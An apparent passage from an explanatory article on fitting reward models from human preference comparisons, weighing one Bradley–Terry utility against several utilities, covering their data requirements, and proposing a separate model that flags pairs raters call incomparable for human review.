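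Fitting several utilities also takes more data than fitting one. If a reward model describes each answer by 25 measurable features, fitting one utility requires comparisons that differ in at least 25 independent ways, whereas Drago and colleagues' condition for their model requires at least 325 distinct differences. Developers must also decide in advance how many values there are, because finding the smallest number that explains a set of unranked pairs is computationally intractable in general. Benavoli and colleagues agree that several utilities are harder to estimate than one, and they expect the extra uncertainty to make an assistant defer more often. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, and so far there is no evidence from human raters that either alternative works better.

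The argument is weaker for the grief rater, who does lose something if the chatbot always consoles or is always frank. But developers might be able to find cases like his without using several utilities. They could keep one score for choosing replies, train a separate model to predict when raters will answer "incomparable", and have people review the pairs it flags. Raters would need to have that button and use it for this purpose, and the model would also flag the explanation rater's harmless pairs.
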